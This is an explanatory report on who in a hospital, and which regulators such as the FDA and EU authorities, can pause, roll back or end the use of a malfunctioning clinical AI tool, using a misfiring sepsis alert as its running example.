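# Who can shut down a misbehaving clinical AI tool in a hospital

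## What can be switched off in a hospital, and which tools the FDA regulates

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, to read scans, to write clinical notes and, in a few pilots, to prescribe. In the United States, the power to stop a tool that goes wrong is divided among the clinicians who use it, the hospital's committees and IT staff, the company that supplies it and, for some tools, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medical devices. Who can act depends largely on the kind of tool.

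Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so many hospitals run a model that watches patients' results and warns staff. At two in the morning, the alert might start to fire on patients who are plainly well, because a laboratory system update that evening changed the units of one blood result and the model now treats normal values as alarming. The nurses on one ward get a dozen alerts in an hour. They can dismiss each one, but they cannot turn the model off. The IT analyst on call could turn it off in a minute but has never been told whether analysts are allowed to. The senior doctor on duty would give the order but does not know whom to call. The vendor's support staff can see the fault but will not touch a customer's live system without approval from a named person. Meanwhile, another ward may have a patient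 who really does have sepsis, whom the alert would catch and a tired night team might miss.

Who may stop a clinical AI tool depends mostly on what the hospital settled, or failed to settle, long before the tool misbehaved. The first question is where the software runs.

### Where each kind of tool runs

The sepsis alert is a prediction model inside the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a hospital's patient notes, results and orders. The model calculates a score from vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive, and shows a warning when the score passes a threshold. Hospital analysts can usually hide the warning, even when the model runs on servers that the EHR company operates. Other vendors run a separate platform on top of the EHR. Bayesian Health does this with its sepsis monitor, according to the company release in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives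 First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. A hospital can stop such a platform by cutting its data feed, but this may also stop other tools that use the same feed. Bayesian's platform, for example, also monitors patients for respiratory failure and cardiac events.

Imaging software analyses copies of scans from the scanner or the hospital's image archive and returns measurements, markings or a flag that moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's list. If the software runs on a hospital server or in the vendor's cloud, the hospital can stop sending it scans. If it is built into the scanner, the hospital may have no way to disable it except by calling the manufacturer or taking the whole scanner out of use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) calls the first arrangement software as a medical device and the second software in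 a medical device.

Note-writing tools listen to a consultation and turn the speech into text. *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, UK government guidance from 2026, gives draft letters and discharge summaries as typical outputs. A clinician can stop one of these tools by not pressing record. The tool usually relies on a vendor's cloud service, which in turn often uses a large language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots) run by a third company. That company can change how the tool behaves without anyone at the hospital doing anything. In August 2026 the FDA asked how makers of medical devices might detect and respond to such changes, through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

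Agents are the newest kind. An agent is software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using other programs. In a hospital, it might book a follow-up visit, or prepare a medication order and file it. The same FDA paper ranks generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) by what it does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels: output that directs nobody, output that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and full autonomy. The higher a tool is on this scale, the less switching it off accomplishes. An alert has no further effect once it is off the screen, but the orders and messages an agent has created remain. To stop an agent, staff have to revoke the account it uses to write to the record, and someone then has to find what it has already done.

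### Pauses, rollbacks and recalls

People use "turn it off" to mean several different things. A *pause* temporarily stops a tool's clinical use while staff examine a suspected fault, which is what the ward in the example needs. A *rollback* returns the software to an earlier version. It would not help in the example, because the change was in the laboratory feed, not the model. *Decommissioning* permanently ends a tool's clinical use at a hospital, for whatever reason. *Retirement* is the decommissioning of a tool that works but that the hospital no longer needs. A *kill switch* is any prepared means of stopping a tool quickly, together with the rule on who may use it. The hospital in the example has no kill switch by this definition, because its analyst has a button but there is no rule on who may use it.

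A *recall* is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a marketed device that violates the law the FDA enforces. *Correction* means fixing or relabelling the device where it is, and *removal* means taking it away. The *manufacturer* is the company legally responsible to the FDA for the device, and may not be the *vendor* that supplies the hospital. A hospital that turns off its sepsis alert has not recalled anything. A manufacturer can carry out a recall by sending new instructions while every copy of the software keeps running.

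People confuse four things when they discuss who "can" stop a tool. The first is the technical ability to stop it, which requires access to servers and passwords. The second is the contractual right, which depends on what the vendor agreement allows each side to suspend and on what terms. The third is the internal mandate, the hospital's own rule on who may give the order. In a well-run hospital, this mandate comes from a governance committee (the body that approves, monitors and ends the use of AI tools). The fourth is the legal duty, which requires someone to act.

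In the example, different people hold these four. The analyst is able to switch the tool off but has no mandate to do so, and the senior doctor, who may well have the mandate, lacks the ability. The vendor has the ability and perhaps a contractual right, but is sensibly reluctant to use either on a live hospital system. Having one of the four does not imply having another. For example, a vendor that can disable a tool remotely is not necessarily responsible for noticing that it has failed. A hospital also doesn't need the FDA's permission to stop using a device that the FDA has cleared.

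### Which software counts as a medical device

A hospital can itself arrange the ability, the right and the mandate to shut down an AI tool, but the legal duty to recall the tool exists only if it is a medical device.

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That definition covers products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, and by itself it would include most clinical AI. In December 2016, Congress excluded five groups of software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Congressional Research Service lists four of them as administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and the storage, transfer or display of data. The fifth is certain *clinical decision support* (CDS),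 software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations.

A device's manufacturer must register with the FDA, report adverse events and maintain a quality system, and the device is subject to recall law. None of these rules apply to software that falls outside the definition of a device, however badly it performs.

CDS software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

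1. Its maker does not intend it to take in or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
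4. It lets that professional review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that fails even one of these criteria is a device. Whether it fails depends mostly on how the FDA interprets their wording, which the agency explains in nonbinding guidance. The 2022 version annoyed much of the industry, and a group called the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to rescind it. The FDA refused in January 2025, defending positions that it loosened within a year, as Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) points out. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced that version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), without a public comment period. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

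The text is worded more cautiously than the announcement. On Criterion 1, the FDA now says that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters do not generally form a "pattern". It treats a single laboratory glucose result as information and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between the two. On Criterion 2, it no longer requires information to be of a kind clinicians commonly discuss, as long as accepted sources support its relevance to care. On Criterion 4, it asks developers to summarize how the software reaches its recommendations, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns them against giving clinicians too much information.

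The main change concerns Criterion 3. In 2022 the FDA held that software was directing the clinician, and was therefore a device, if it offered one specific answer where a list of options might have been possible. Developers complained that this forced them to pad out a list even when only one choice was medically sensible. The FDA still holds that a specific output fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the discretion no longer covers it. The FDA does not explain how a developer should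 show that only one option is appropriate, as Covington (2026) and others soon noted.

Some lawyers treat enforcement discretion as if it were exemption from the device definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) is more precise, and the wording supports its reading. It says such software fails Criterion 3, remains a device, and goes unregulated only because the FDA has chosen not to regulate it, a choice the agency has kept the flexibility to withdraw. The distinction usually makes no practical difference to a developer, but it matters to a hospital with a misbehaving tool, because the FDA would have a legal route to act against a harmful tool under enforcement discretion and none against one outside the device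 definition.

### A stroke scan, a sepsis alert and a clinic note

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses images to tell whether a stroke was caused by a blocked vessel or a bleed. The distinction matters because the treatment for a blockage can kill a patient who is bleeding. The software fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a medical image, Criterion 2 because an image is not "medical information" in the required sense, and Criterion 3 because it produces a specific diagnosis. Enforcement discretion does not apply, since it excuses only a failure of Criterion 3.

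Software that works from a radiologist's written report can still be regulated as a device. One of the FDA's examples is a triage program that uses the reported findings and other patient information to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA considers it a device because its output is specific and the decision is urgent.

Urgency also brings the sepsis alert under FDA regulation, though law firms have given their clients different accounts of this. In 2022 the FDA listed support for time-critical decisions among the features that made software fail Criterion 3, but the 2026 text omits it. In an article about the FDA relaxing its oversight, Health Law Advisor lists this removal first among the edits to Criterion 3 and describes the deleted item as a feature that had made software a medical device. That describes the deletion accurately, but a hospital lawyer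 who read no further would conclude that an urgent alert may now escape regulation.

Other commentaries were less certain. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) suggested that the move might signal that urgency no longer counts under Criterion 3, but noted that the FDA's own examples imply it does. The law firm Polsinelli, in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), noted that the guidance still mentioned time-critical software under Criterion 3, questioned whether this was an oversight, and warned that urgent tools still ran a higher risk of being classed as devices. The mention probably was an oversight, since the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making.

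Covington, like Gonzalez and Newberger, takes the stricter view that nothing of substance changed, and Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) calls the looser interpretation plainly wrong. The FDA moved urgency from its account of Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, where it states that software "intended for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". Its examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to "detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alert a professional. It counts this software as a device because the output is a specific diagnosis or directive, including "an alarm which supports time-critical decision-making".

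The stricter reading is right. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device, so moving a disqualifying feature from one criterion to another exempts nothing. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirmed this at a webinar on 11 March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. They told developers that urgency no longer counted under Criterion 3 but still counted under Criterion 4, and they showed the stroke or sepsis alarm as a device. If anything, the move makes regulation harder to avoid, because the new enforcement discretion covers tools that fail Criterion 3 by giving a single answer. If urgency counted only under Criterion 3, a developer might have argued that the discretion also covered urgent single answers. That argument is not available under Criterion 4.

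A sepsis model may also fail Criterion 1 because of its inputs. Software fails this criterion if it analyses a pattern, and the FDA considers hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings a pattern, even when they come from the health record. Many models used to monitor patients for deterioration rely on similar data.

It is unclear where "time-critical" ends. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion for a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant also gets discretion. However, the FDA calls software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure time-critical without specifying a period. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions,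 which it believes grows under time pressure. Cooley objects that the FDA cites only one article to support this, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and argues that physicians make urgent decisions all day. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but it does not change which tools the FDA regards as devices today.

Bayesian Health's clearance in May 2026 was the first for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, and such monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight, according to the company's release in Health IT Outcomes. The company has an obvious interest in saying this about its competitors, but if it is right, a hospital can be running an alert that the FDA considers a device, from a supplier that has never dealt with the FDA as a device manufacturer. The FDA could act against such a tool, but the hospital can't assume that anyone at the supplier is collecting fault reports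 or preparing a recall.

Models that hospitals build for themselves are even more awkward to regulate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

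The regulatory status of the note-writing assistant is the least settled of the three. If it only transcribes a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct, it is probably not a device. According to Covington, the FDA has previously signalled that it counts software that facilitates clinical documentation as administrative support, which falls outside the device definition without having to meet the CDS criteria. The 2026 guidance also lists help with assembling discharge papers as an example of non-device CDS, provided the software meets Criterion 4. But Covington finds it unclear how the agency views the full range of these tools, which is understandable because vendors keep adding features. Software that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines gets enforcement discretion if a professional reviews and finalises the text. The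 FDA will regulate the software if it analyses the image itself or draws its diagnosis from sources that nobody can verify. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is also a device, so an assistant that analyses body sounds may be treated differently from one that only processes speech.

One product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA looks at them separately. A hospital that checked the regulatory status of its note-writing tool when it bought the product should therefore check again when an update adds a "suggested diagnosis" box. It should not expect to find an FDA clearance that answers the question. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and as of June 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find none that used generative AI. MedTech Dive reported the same in September.

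Hardly any policy applies to agents. The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments on it closed on 19 October. In it, the agency accepts that some agents may be devices and others may not, but, as Covington observes, it does not say how to tell them apart. Judging by the existing criteria, an agent that books appointments looks like administrative support. An agent that places a treatment order on its own gives no clinician a recommendation to review, so it probably meets neither Criterion 3 nor Criterion 4.

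The table shows how this applies to each kind of tool. "Outside body" means a public authority acting under device law. A vendor can also stop any tool it hosts, subject to its contract.

| Kind of tool | Likely status under the 2026 guidance | Outside body that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging software that analyses scans | Device | FDA |
| Time-critical alert, such as for sepsis | Device, even if the supplier never sought clearance | FDA |
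| Slower prediction or single recommendation that meets the other criteria | Device under enforcement discretion | FDA, if it withdraws its discretion |
| List of options whose basis the clinician can review | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | None |
| Note-writing assistant that only drafts | Probably not a device | Probably none |
| Note-writing assistant that also proposes a diagnosis | Depends on its inputs, its sources and the clinician's review | FDA, if that function is a device |
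| Agent for administrative tasks | Probably not a device | Probably none |
| Agent that takes clinical action | Probably a device; no specific policy yet | Probably the FDA |

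## Who has the authority to pause or end a tool's use

Even where the FDA has power over a tool, it will not act quickly. Someone at the hospital makes the first decision to stop, and no general federal rule specifies who. This could be the clinician at the bedside, the tool's clinical owner (the named clinician accountable for its use in care), the head of clinical software or IT, a governance committee, or an executive. The people nearest the patient can act within seconds but can usually stop only one output. An executive can stop all use of the tool and end its contract, but may not hear of the fault for days.

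Pausing a tool and permanently ending its use need different rules. Someone has to be able to order a pause at any hour, even on incomplete information, and the hospital can reverse it the next morning if that person was wrong. Permanently ending a tool's use is much harder to undo and can wait for a proper review.

### Clinicians at the bedside

A nurse or doctor can normally decline to act on a single output from an AI tool without asking anyone. The argument for giving them more power is that they see faults first. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), points out that clinicians, patients and families have traditionally been the ones who notice when care has gone wrong. Patients can rarely see an AI tool at work, so staff must notice most of its faults.

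Some nurses say they cannot override even a single output. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members in early 2024, according to Advisory Board (2024). Half said their employers used algorithms to work out patient acuity, a measure of how much nursing a patient needs. Of these, 69% said the computer's figure differed from their own assessment, partly because it depends on nurses charting in real time, which they said their workload made unrealistic. In *Risky Business*, the union reports that 29% could not override the software when they disagreed with it. The union campaigns on this issue and its respondents chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for nurses in general. The question was also about overriding individual determinations, not stopping the tool.

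In a case the Associated Press reported in March 2025, a hospital computer in Nevada flagged an emergency patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse found that the patient was on dialysis, which makes a large dose dangerous, and said so. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor stepped in. The obstacle to overriding the alert was the hospital's rules, or at least the supervisor's reading of them, rather than the software.

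The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a similar complaint in November 2026. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override an AI system that schedules shifts. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, and the system isn't clinical, so her story isn't evidence that nobody on a ward could stop a clinical tool. But Wells and Park say that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A nurse in that position wouldn't know whom to call about a faulty alert.

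Giving every clinician an override also protects patients less than it may seem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, argues that a human check is insufficient if clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have no time to question the output, or get too many recommendations to look at. For example, a nurse who overrides a dozen false alerts in an hour can still miss a real one that follows.

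Letting any nurse or doctor switch the alert off for the whole hospital is risky because a mistaken stop also harms patients. A clinician on one ward sees only that ward's alerts and cannot tell whether the model is catching cases elsewhere. Sepsis models exist because experienced staff miss sepsis, so a clinician's impression that patients look fine is weaker evidence of a fault than it feels at the time. A nurse quoted by the University of California describes a period when every emergency patient had to go through a labour-intensive sepsis protocol, until an AI model began to weed out those who were not seriously at risk. If someone stopped that model by mistake, staff would have to treat every emergency patient as a suspected case again or guess.

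Trial evidence suggests that patients can lose a large benefit when a tool is stopped. CONCERN is an early-warning system that looks for signs of worry in how nurses chart. In a randomised trial at two US health systems, patients on units that used it had roughly a third lower risk of dying. Rossetti (2026), a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, links the outcomes to earlier escalation of care. If a tool works as well as CONCERN did, a mistaken pause that nobody reviews until Monday could lead to deaths. Most hospital tools have no comparable evidence, so the harm from mistakenly stopping them is unknown.

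The objection applies mainly to pauses that cover much of the hospital or last a long time. It is a weak argument against letting the senior nurse or doctor on duty pause a tool on one ward for an hour while someone with more knowledge of the wider hospital investigates.

### The clinical owner

The clinical owner is the obvious person to pause a tool across the whole hospital, because they should know what the tool is for, what the wards do without it, and which complaints are routine. If the hospital keeps an on-call rota, staff can reach the owner or a deputy by phone in minutes.

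Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, assigns each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. When staff reporting a safety event flag that AI was involved, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary safety review and work with both owners. The owners make the agreed fix, and severe events go to AI governance leaders as needed. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke's AI evaluation and governance programme, describe this arrangement in some detail but do not say that either owner may pause a tool alone.

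In *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*, Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026) propose a single "AI-System Owner" with primary accountability for a system's performance, safety and effect on operations. They warn that without one responsible person, a project tends to suffer from poor communication and unclear priorities. Their framework covers tools that hospitals build themselves and is based on workshops with hospital staff, unions, insurers and officials, mostly from Germany. They mostly describe harm to projects, but the same problem could easily arise in an emergency, with a clinical owner and a model owner each assuming that the other has decided to pause the tool. Duke's split between these roles makes sense because few people understand both the ward and the model. However, the clinician should have the final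 word on pausing a tool, because the question is whether patients are safer with it on or off.

In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) asks for both a named clinical owner and an oversight body. He argues that governance works only when someone has "both the information and authority to act". Ngwu is a surgeon, and his paper is a viewpoint about heart tests, with no data on how hospitals fare under this arrangement.

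The main argument against relying on the owner is that owners tend to like their tools. Joyce and colleagues note that the clinical owner is also commonly called the "champion". This is often someone who argued for the purchase and trained the staff, and who may need a lot of convincing that the tool has gone wrong. The white paper's remedy is a separate governance team that shares as few members as possible with the team running the tool. The equivalent in an emergency is to let at least one other person order a pause without the owner's agreement.

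Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign accountability when a tool's owner goes on holiday or changes jobs. If the list of owners still names someone who has left, it won't help an analyst who needs to reach the owner at night.

### The heads of informatics and IT

Many hospitals have a chief medical information officer (CMIO), usually a doctor who oversees clinical software, and a chief information officer (CIO), who runs all of the hospital's computing. Both have authority over the analysts who can change the system, so either officer can stop nearly any tool inside the health record in minutes.

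A chief medical information officer (CMIO) can also stop several tools at once, which nobody lower down can do. When a laboratory changes the units of a blood result, the sepsis alert may be only the first tool affected. Its owner could correctly pause it without learning that a kidney-injury model was using the same faulty data. A CMIO who hears about the problem would think to ask which other tools depend on that data feed.

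A chief information officer (CIO) without clinical training can judge whether a tool's data are broken but not whether a ward can cope without its alerts. The CIO and the chief medical information officer (CMIO) may also lack control over software that a department bought itself, such as a scan reader in radiology. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports that University of Wisconsin Health (UW Health) gives IT staff a prominent role in governing AI but treats each deployment as a clinical project, much like a new treatment guideline. It seems right to treat stopping a tool as a clinical decision too. The CMIO is a good second person to call, with authority to pause the tool when its owner is unreachable or unwilling, and the CIO is a good person to carry out the order.

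### Governance committees

UW Health initially set up a separate workgroup for each model, in which doctors, nurses, data scientists and others checked the model against local patients. These groups worked quickly, but nobody could oversee all the models or hold them to the same standard, so the health system created a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee. The committee vets proposals, sets principles and commissions a sub-committee for each tool, which keeps meeting after launch to monitor performance. The main committee reports to the existing clinical and informatics leadership.

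By August 2022 this structure had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications that included sepsis, falls and emergency department crowding. According to Liao and colleagues, one of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It became unnecessary when patient numbers rose and the hospital increased its daily staffing. Neither retired tool was faulty, so the retirements show that the structure can end a tool's use in an orderly way when there is no hurry, but not how fast it could stop a dangerous one.

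The committee's remit does not necessarily cover AI inside an FDA-approved device if the health system cannot modify the model and its performance is well characterised, such as software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. This is partly reasonable because the manufacturer has tested the device and the hospital has no settings to adjust. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, warns that market authorisation isn't sufficient evidence that a tool is safe or fits the workflow in a particular setting. A hospital can usually still stop using a device it cannot modify, so someone needs the authority to make that decision. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI that a vendor has embedded in a larger product without calling it an algorithm.

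Larger hospital systems have larger committees, such as the 25-member one at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals. It includes technology, clinical, ethics, mission and finance staff, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and CommonSpirit's dashboard tracks 260 active tools. It also dropped a vendor of note-writing software that could not meet its requirements on patient data. *Avoiding Missteps* presents this as proof of governance with "real teeth", and the committee did use its power against an existing supplier. However, the dispute was about data use and arose during a contract renegotiation, so it doesn't show whether the committee could quickly stop a tool that malfunctions in use, such as a sepsis alert that starts to misfire on a Saturday.

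Hospital committees seem to have better-developed processes for approving tools than for ending their use. At Bryan Health, five sub-groups review each proposed tool, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each sub-group has its own twelve-question assessment. Joyce and colleagues, who describe the system approvingly, report that Bryan is still defining its criteria for overseeing tools after deployment.

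A committee is a good choice for ending a tool's use. It can weigh evidence from several wards, no single advocate of the tool controls it, and a shared decision is easier to defend to colleagues who liked the tool. Committees can also act under pressure, as the University of Michigan's did when it turned off a sepsis alert early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But a committee of 25 people cannot meet at two in the morning. If only the committee can pause a tool, a faulty one will keep running until the next meeting, unless the chair can act on the committee's behalf.

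Many hospitals have no such committee. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which writes guidance for health organisations, reports in a slide deck for community clinics, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), that 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI tools and fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing them. The slides give no source for either number, so both are best read as rough. It would be a mistake for a small hospital to wait until it has built a UW-style structure before deciding who can pause a tool. Ngwu ties his requirements to roles rather than to any one committee structure, because institutions differ in size and resources. Two named clinicians and a phone rota would meet most of the requirements for a pause.

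### Executives and boards

A chief executive or chief medical officer can stop any tool everywhere it is used and end the contract for it. They are also the only people on the list who can promise to pay for extra nurses while a tool is off.

The chief executive of Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, wrote accountability for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate one, the American Hospital Association reports. Cross-functional teams evaluate, approve and run the tools within their own areas, and aim to decide on each idea within 30 days. The advantage is that a safety problem with an AI tool reaches the people who already deal with safety problems. A possible drawback is that a tool used in several areas has several sets of overseers, and one of them must have the authority to stop it.

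Executives are a poor choice to order the first pause. They are far from the ward, and they may be reluctant to stop a tool because they have often announced it in public or signed a large contract for it. An executive might also overreact to a bad headline and order a hospital-wide stop that the clinicians think is unsafe. Executives' authority is most useful when the clinical owner and the CMIO disagree, or when ending a tool means breaking a contract. Hospitals should also require that executives be told about serious events, in line with Joyce and colleagues' recommendation of escalation to senior leadership.

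### What the guidance asks for

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, so its views carry weight with hospital managers. In September 2025 it published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with CHAI (CHAI, 2025). Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* calls the guidance a high-level framework. Its seven elements cover matters such as governance, monitoring and the reporting of safety events. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) stresses its advice that people with technical experience should fill the key roles. The guidance does not name a position with the authority to stop a tool, and Yoo, Ratican and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick note that it is voluntary.

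CHAI got closer to the question in May 2026 with a set of governance playbooks. In the slides, it advises organisations to appoint an AI governance lead, define "escalation and override paths", and set clear criteria for decommissioning a tool. This is a useful list of decisions, but each hospital still has to make them. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification at about the same time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers a hospital's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training, but does not certify individual tools, such as a sepsis alert.

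The Duke-Margolis paper goes further. It says that before a tool goes live, the team deploying it should have a plan for pausing or disabling it and a substitute workflow for when it is offline. The team should also name the people who will review monitoring results and manage updates, and say "who is accountable for final safety-related decisions". The paper therefore calls for a named person for each tool, but it leaves the hospital to choose that person's role. Accountability for the final decision also does not necessarily include authority to make the first one at night. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* likewise says governance should clarify who has control and how escalation works, but it gives no further detail.

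The guidance could have required every tool to have at least one person, reachable at any hour, who may pause it without asking anyone else. A hospital of any size could follow that rule. It is fair to leave the person's job title open, because a rule that named the CMIO would be useless to a rural hospital without one. But without the requirement, a hospital can satisfy every document here with a committee, a policy and an escalation chart, and still have an analyst making phone calls at two in the morning to find someone who will approve a pause.

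### Legal duties to stop

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk AI system ("deployers") must monitor it. If its use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider, the distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay and suspend use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. High-risk systems include most AI that counts as a medical device under EU law.

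The Act borrows its definition of a risk from EU product law, under which a danger counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Without that limit, hospitals would have to suspend tools constantly, because medicine is full of risk. A sepsis alert with the usual share of false alarms would not qualify, but one that had started to flag normal blood results as alarming probably would. A hospital therefore has some room to weigh a fault against the tool's benefits when it decides whether the duty to suspend applies. Once the duty applies, the article has no exception for a hospital that believes its patients would be worse off without the tool.

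Article 26 places the duty on the hospital as an organisation. It also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring someone who can stop a tool, though the hospital still chooses that person. Public authorities have an extra duty that is simpler to apply. They must not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

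None of these duties binds a hospital yet. The EU had planned to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the law firm CMS. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, changed the dates. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Even then, some duties may not fully apply to those products, because the amending text from the Council of the European Union allows particular AI Act requirements to be limited where product law already gives the same or better protection.

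In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI tools that do not meet its minimum practices. It covers the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, and tools for diagnosis and treatment are presumed to be high-impact. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. Agencies had a year to comply.

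A veterans' hospital could therefore have to stop using a sepsis model because nobody completed the assessment, even if the model has never made a serious mistake. The paperwork rule doesn't help when a tool with complete paperwork malfunctions. The memo gives only one official a personal power here, the agency's chief AI officer, who can let a non-compliant tool keep running by waiving a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would increase the risk to safety. The memo leaves the department to decide who on a ward may stop a tool.

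Utah supervises individual AI products through pilots that the state must approve. One company's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications there. In October 2026, the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

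The physician's power to stop the tool shrinks at each stage. At first, the physician can block any prescription before the patient gets it. By the last stage, checks are weekly, so a fault that appears the day after one could continue for most of a week unless a patient or pharmacist notices it first. The state can end a pilot by withdrawing its approval. Most US hospitals face no regulator with that much power over software that isn't a medical device. These pilots serve patients directly, outside hospital wards, but a hospital that wants to let an AI agent write prescriptions could copy the staged approach, provided someone can also move the tool back a stage.

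### An authority table for the sepsis alert

For each tool, a hospital can write half a page stating who may pause or end its use. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes a RACI matrix, a table that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The format suits a purchasing project, but for an emergency it lacks a column for time, and the "consulted" category is dangerous at night because it can lead staff to wait.

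The table below is a worked example for the sepsis alert in a medium-sized hospital whose contract lets it pause the alert without the vendor's consent. The time limits are judgements, and a hospital with fewer staff at night might need longer ones.

| Decision | Who may decide | Who must confirm, and by when | If nobody confirms in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard one alert | The nurse or doctor treating the patient | Nobody | Does not apply |
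| Pause on one ward | The charge nurse or senior doctor on duty | The clinical owner or on-call deputy, within 1 hour | The ward stays paused and the CMIO on call decides |
| Pause across the hospital | The clinical owner, the on-call deputy or the CMIO on call, each acting alone | A second person from the same list, within 4 hours | The alert stays paused and the executive on call decides |
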